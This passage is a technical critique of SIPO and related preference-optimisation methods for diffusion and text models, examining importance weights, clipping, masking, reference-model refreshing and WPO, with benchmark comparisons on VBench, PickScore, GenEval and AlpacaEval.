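The second ratio is more closely related to path error. Multiplying the step ratios along a noised path, together with the corresponding ratio for the starting noise, gives

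p_θ(path, x_0) / q(path | x_0)

With enough noised paths, weighting each path in proportion to this product would approximate the path posterior. A single factor is not enough, because it can adjust the choice of x_{t−1} given x_t but cannot correct for x_t having been drawn with fresh noise.

A single factor cannot identify foreign images on average either. For t > 1 and any noisy state,

average of u_t over q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0) = ∫ p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) dx_{t−1} = 1

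This holds for a photograph, an image from FLUX or one of the model's own images, and only the typical ratio differs. If both distributions have the same variance, the median of u_t is exp(−w_t‖ε − ε_θ‖²), where w_t is the factor from the Diffusion-DPO loss. A low ratio therefore usually means that the network predicted the noise badly, which need not indicate source mismatch or path error.

If the denominator uses the reference model instead, the ratio starts at 1 for every image and measures how far training has moved the model. This ratio would be suitable for correcting one step of a path sampled from the reference model, but it doesn't account for the other generators that produced images in Pick-a-Pic.

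There is also some doubt about the scale of the reported weights. At t = 500, the usual Stable Diffusion 1.5 schedule gives w_t ≈ 0.0033. If the average squared error per value is 0.05, the error summed over the whole state is 819 and the median ratio is about 0.065. Yet Yang and colleagues plot weights that level off near 1 between t = 500 and 600, in a paper mainly about video models, whose states are much larger. Their code may average the error over the values in a state instead of summing it, which would make the weight a measure of denoising quality rather than a probability ratio.

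### The final SIPO loss

SIPO puts the weight inside the preference objective. With w = p_θ(x_0)/q(x_0), training should maximise

average over stored images of w r(x_0) − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Exact weights leave the original objective unchanged, so the best model should still be proportional to p_ref exp(r/β). Yang and colleagues instead obtain a target proportional to p_ref exp(w r/β). The extra w appears because they apply it to the reward but not to the log-ratio inside the KL divergence, although both are averaged over the model's outputs. If they had weighted both terms, w would have been a common factor and dropped out of the target.

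Suppose the reference model makes equal numbers of portraits and landscapes, β is 1, and the rewards are 0 for portraits and 1 for landscapes. The correct target is 73% landscapes. With the earlier weights of 0.375 and 3.5, the SIPO target is 97%. Adding 1 to both rewards leaves the correct target unchanged but moves the SIPO target to 99.9%. Only the difference between rewards can be learned from preference data, so the SIPO target depends on a constant that cannot be determined from the data.

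Solving the target formula for the reward introduces the inverse weight, 1/w. The normalising constant then cancels between winner and loser only if both have the same weight. Yang and colleagues therefore use one shared weight and replace the image ratio with the step ratio. The main text of the 2026 version gives

L = −log sigmoid( W × [winner's term − loser's term] ), with W = max( clip(1/u_t^w), clip(1/u_t^l) )

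Each term is β times the log-ratio for one step.

The main text multiplies the margin by the shared inverse weight, while the appendix divides by it. If u_t is 0.5 for both images, the inverse is 2, which clipping reduces to 1.1. The margin is therefore multiplied by 1.1 in the main text and by 0.91 in the appendix. In their ICML slides, Yang and colleagues give the same loss as the main text but describe the weighting as favouring reliable updates, which fits the appendix better. With ε = 0.1, either version has about the same effect as changing β by 10%.

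The original estimate was unbiased, but this one is not, because the step ratio is the wrong ratio for the source, and clipping would introduce bias even with the right one. Placing the weight inside the sigmoid adds a further distortion, since the same weight can increase one pair's influence and reduce another's. For a pair with a scaled margin of 0, a multiplier of 1.1 strengthens the gradient by 10%. At a margin of 2, it weakens the gradient by 8%, because the pair counts as better ranked in the loss.

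Yang and colleagues also argue that the inverse weight discourages extreme probabilities. The product (q/p) log(p/p_ref) peaks when p is about 2.7 times p_ref and then declines. Clipping largely removes this limit, because once q/p falls below 0.9 the weight stays constant and the product rises again with log p. For losing samples, the unclipped weight would encourage extreme probabilities, because it would push p down harder as p approached zero.

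### How much clipping and masking achieve alone

VBench scores generated videos on 16 aspects of quality and agreement with the prompt. Yang and colleagues trained on 10,000 human-labelled preference pairs.

| Training | CogVideoX-2B, 500 updates | CogVideoX-2B, 1,000 updates | CogVideoX-5B | Wan2.1-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.91 | 80.91 | 81.91 | 84.26 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 81.16 | 67.28 | 82.02 | 84.41 |
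| DPO-C&M | 81.37 | 81.46 | 82.17 | 84.54 |
| SIPO | 81.53 | 81.68 | 82.28 | 84.78 |

After 1,000 updates, Diffusion-DPO has collapsed. SIPO leads it by 14.40 points, and DPO-C&M accounts for 14.18 of them. Across the four columns, SIPO's extra weighting adds only 0.11 to 0.24. No method improves on the untrained model by a full point, so the main benefit is preventing damage.

Yang and colleagues used different settings for the methods they compared on video, with β = 2 for Diffusion-DPO, its best value in their tests, and β = 0.02 for their own methods. The human evaluation is better evidence that SIPO improves on clipping and masking alone. Across 200 prompts, 12 annotators ranked SIPO first 67% of the time and DPO-C&M first 29%.

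On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore was 20.73 before training, 20.97 with Diffusion-DPO, 21.57 with DPO-C&M and 21.68 with SIPO. Clipping and masking again account for most of SIPO's gain over Diffusion-DPO. But in a second test that kept the best of five images for each prompt, Diffusion-DPO scored 21.89, DPO-C&M 21.88 and SIPO 22.01. Choosing the best of five may hide some of the damage that masking prevents.

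For FLUX.1-dev, the researchers made 5,000 preference pairs, using an object detector to judge the images. SIPO raised the GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.85, mainly through better counting and positioning. The score stayed at 0.82 with Diffusion-DPO and reached 0.83 with fine-tuning on high-scoring images. The researchers did not test DPO-C&M on FLUX.1-dev, so the separate effect of the weights on this model is unknown.

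#### Sensitivity to β

With very small values of β, Diffusion-DPO scored far below the base Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS. It did best near β = 1 and slightly worse at 10. SIPO varied little over the same range and still worked well at 0.02. A multiplier between 0.9 and 1.1 cannot compensate for a fiftyfold change in β, so the mask more likely explains SIPO's stability, because it removes steps where denoising has deteriorated, however weak the penalty is.

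A clipping parameter of ε = 0.1 scored best, and 0.2 scored almost as well. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower score at 0.05 to too little training signal, and the decline above 0.2 to higher variance.

#### Tests with less source mismatch

SIPO also helped when the data were fresh. In each of ten training rounds, the researchers generated new outputs for 3,000 prompts and ranked them with a fixed reward model. Diffusion-DPO got worse over the rounds, while SIPO held steady or improved slightly and finished with a win rate more than 15% higher. Less over-optimization explains this difference better than source mismatch, which is an unlikely cause because each round started with new outputs.

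The 2025 version includes a test on text models, where path error cannot arise. The starting model wrote all the training answers, so source mismatch was also small at first. On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate to 31.8%, compared with 26.8% for DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 43.5% with the method and 40.3% with DPO. SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, did slightly better on both, at 32.1% and 44.7%. These gains suggest that changing the DPO loss can help even when there is little error of either kind to correct.

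### Refreshing the reference model

Another approach is to update the reference model during training. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, copied the current weights into the reference every 32 to 128 updates. Without a limit, this made the model lose its ability to generate plausible images, so they estimated how far the reference had moved from the original model and stopped updating it once that distance passed a threshold.

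The estimate compares the two models' denoising errors on preferred samples with added noise, so even this safeguard depends on reconstructed paths. The estimate was sometimes negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be, so Kang and colleagues used its absolute value.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-DPO beat the original model 69.4% of the time, averaged over five automatic scores. Refreshing the reference raised this to 76.8%. Adding more training at high noise levels and weighting those levels more heavily raised it to 78.8%. Fine-tuning on only the preferred images also reached 76.8%, so refreshing the reference did no better by itself.

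The improvement does not seem to come simply from letting the model move further. Reducing β from 5,000 to 1,000 barely changed the win rate, and raising the learning rate fivefold cut it to 24.4%.

Refreshing the reference model can make the log-ratio more accurate, because the two divergences that make up its error nearly cancel when the models are close. But only the current model's divergence enters the gradient, so the misdirected part of the update remains. The stored images also stay the same, so the source mismatch does too. Refreshing does reset the margin to zero, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly regain influence.

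Work on text models describes risks in both keeping an old reference model and replacing it with a newer one. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that an old reference leads to large log-ratios and noisy gradients, so it refreshes the reference when the current model has drifted too far from it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that a new reference can carry the effects of noisy preferences into the next round.

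### Weighting by the current model's likelihood

*WPO* (2024) comes closer to addressing source mismatch in text models. It gives more weight to stored pairs that the current model is likely to write, so that old data act more like new samples. For left-to-right models, these likelihoods can be computed exactly.

A likelihood is only the numerator of an importance weight. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a proper correction also divides by the probability of each answer under the model that wrote it. Omitting this denominator is correct only if that model was equally likely to write every answer.

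In the example with portraits and landscapes, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 turn the dataset's 80/20 split into 63/37, about a third of the way to the model's 30/70. If the dataset had already matched the model, the same weights would have moved it away from the model's split, to 16/84. Even so, the paper reports that WPO consistently improved on DPO in its own experiments. Favouring answers the model is already likely to produce may be useful even when it does not reproduce the model's distribution.

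According to *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), WPO holds the weights fixed when computing the gradient, since training could otherwise lower the loss just by shrinking the weights of difficult pairs. WPO also keeps DPO's relative margin, so a preferred answer can still become less likely.

Applying WPO to an image model would require p_θ(x_0). Replacing it with an ELBO would bring path error into the weights, and exponentiating differences summed over thousands of values could give one image nearly all the weight. Averaging over the values would prevent that but would leave little more than a preference for images that the model denoises well, which is close to what DPO-C&M already uses. Filtering out unlikely pairs is the extreme case of weighting, where every weight is 0 or 1. It can remove images that disrupt training because the model is unlikely to generate them,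 but new samples are needed to learn which of the model's outputs missing from the dataset people would prefer.
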